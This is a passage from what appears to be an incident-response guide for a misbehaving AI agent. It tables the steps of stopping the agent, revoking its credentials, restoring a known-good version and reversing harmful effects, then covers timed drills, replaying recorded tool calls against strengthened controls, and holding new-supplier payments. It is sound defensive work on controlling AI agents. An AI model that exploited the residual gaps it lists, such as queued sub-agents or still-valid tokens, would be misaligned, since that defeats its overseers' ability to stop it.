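| Stop the agent | The alert appears | Its last action has taken effect | Queued payments and sub-agents |
| Revoke its credentials | Someone orders the revocation | Every service refuses the old credential | Copies of keys, and tokens that services accept until they expire |
| Restore a known-good version | Someone decides to restore it | The restored agent passes its conformance tests | False entries in the saved memory |
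| Reverse the effects | Investigators have listed the harmful actions | The company's records are correct again | Orders and messages that have reached outsiders |

The company should run each exercise several times, including once at night, and record the slowest result as well as the average. It should set time limits beforehand. For example, the exercise might fail if any service still accepts the old credential two minutes after the order to revoke it.

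Practice 7 adds a useful final check: replaying the incident against the strengthened controls. If the team only runs the model again, the agent may behave differently and never reach the harmful step, so the team should feed the recorded tool calls directly to the strengthened controls and confirm that these controls block the harmful calls.

Restoring the agent doesn't recover money that has already left the bank. The agencies recommend making actions reversible as well as auditing them, so the company could hold the first payment to any new supplier for 24 hours to give staff time to cancel it.
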